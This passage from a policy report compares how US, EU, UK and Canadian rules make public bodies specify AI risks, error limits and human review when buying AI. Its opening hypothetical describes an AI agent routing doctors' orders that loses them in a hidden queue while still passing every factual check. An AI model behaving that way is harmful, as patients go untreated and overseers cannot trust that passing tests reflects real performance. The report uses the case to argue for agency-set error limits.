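An agency still has to deal with hazards that depend on its own work. The clause would not reveal, for example, that an AI agent routing doctors' orders was losing them in a hidden queue, as the veterans' health record did. The agent could lose orders this way while answering every factual question correctly, protecting all the data and never changing.

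The drafts made it harder to adapt the clause to such cases. GSA's March draft would have let an agency and a supplier agree in an individual order to change the terms on data, privacy, portability and model changes, but not those on human oversight or evaluation. The June draft removed this option and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment. An agency can still put an error limit in its own description of the work, where the disability office's table of requirements would belong.

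### What the budget office requires of agencies

The White House budget office, OMB, instead gives duties to the agency. Its memo M-25-21 sets out the minimum practices for high-impact AI. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directs agencies to include contract terms on data rights, protection from dependence on one vendor, continued testing, and notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025.

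The two memos and the clause can work together. An agency cannot assess a model's likely effects without information from the supplier, and the March draft required contractors to provide what an agency needed for its assessment under M-25-21. M-25-21 then requires the agency to describe the harm to the people concerned. But because OMB sets no maximum error rate, an agency could complete every minimum practice, find that its AI wrongly refuses 1 in 50 qualifying claimants, and still approve it.

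OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to apply the practices to high-impact AI they already used. A chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB, and the agency must publish summaries of them. The second ground is broad enough that the executives who launched Phoenix without retroactive pay processing could have argued that any further delay was an unacceptable obstacle.

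A low number of waivers would not prove that agencies comply, because an agency needs no waiver if it decides that a use is not high-impact. An auditor would have to check the uses that agencies left out of the high-impact category as well as those they put in it. M-25-21 also does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have covered AI that selects military targets.

GAO's 2026 review cannot show whether the memos work, because the newest contract it examined dates from February 2025, two months before OMB issued them. Its findings would predict agencies' current behaviour well only if the memos had made little difference. England's widely ignored clinical safety standards show that rules can have little effect.

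### Europe, Canada and Britain

Other governments also oblige public bodies to describe the risks of AI. The table compares what each approach makes a buyer specify.

| Approach | Must the buyer describe possible harms? | Must it set a maximum error rate? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's clause | No | No | Mandatory in the GSA contracts it covers |
| OMB's M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact uses | No | Binds agencies, which may waive it |
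| EU AI Act | Yes, for most high-risk uses by public bodies | No, but the supplier must declare the system's accuracy | Law |
| EU model contractual clauses | In part, through the description of the intended use | The parties can record an accuracy level | Voluntary |
| Canada's directive | Yes, through a questionnaire | No | Binding government policy |
| UK transparency records | Yes, in a published record | No | Mandatory policy for central government |

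The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. Before a public body first uses such a system, Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment must cover the groups affected, the specific harms they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. For the disability office, this assessment would be a good start on the hazard and human-review parts of its requirements. Article 26 adds duties to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

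Article 15 still sets no error rate. It requires the system's provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to state that level in the instructions. The office would learn how accurate the provider considers the system, but would have to decide whether that was good enough for its own claimants.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions. The Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. Each member state may decide how far to fine its own public bodies, so a body that ignores its duties may face a smaller penalty than a company would.

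The EU's model contractual clauses come closest to a standard contract with blanks. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other uses. It updated both in March 2025. The full version has annexes where the parties describe the intended purpose, the data, human oversight measures and the level of accuracy. The disability office could enter its limit of 1 in 1,000 there. But the clauses are voluntary, and a buyer can copy the supplier's own accuracy figure into the annex without thinking about claimants.

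In Britain, guidance on buying AI is advisory, but central departments must publish records about their algorithmic tools. Each record covers what the tool does, how people oversee it and what risks the department has identified. Departments have been slow to publish these records, and usually do so once they are trying out or using a tool, which can be too late to change the contract.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the only one of these approaches that clearly covers simple rules as well as learned models. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems that follow rules written by people. It would cover both the monthly earnings limit that cut off the cleaner and a scheme like Robodebt.

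Before using a system, a Canadian department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high, and the department's duties grow with the level. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires testing for unintended bias, continued monitoring and a way for people to challenge decisions, and it gives the government the right to test proprietary software for an audit or investigation.

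One weakness of the scoring is that a deduction can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. That requirement applies at the third level, which starts above 50 per cent of the maximum risk score, but not at the second. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk gets a 15 per cent deduction, so a system with a raw score of 58 per cent can drop to the second level. Some of the points reward consultation and planning, so a department could qualify for the deduction without having measured how many people the system wrongly refuses.
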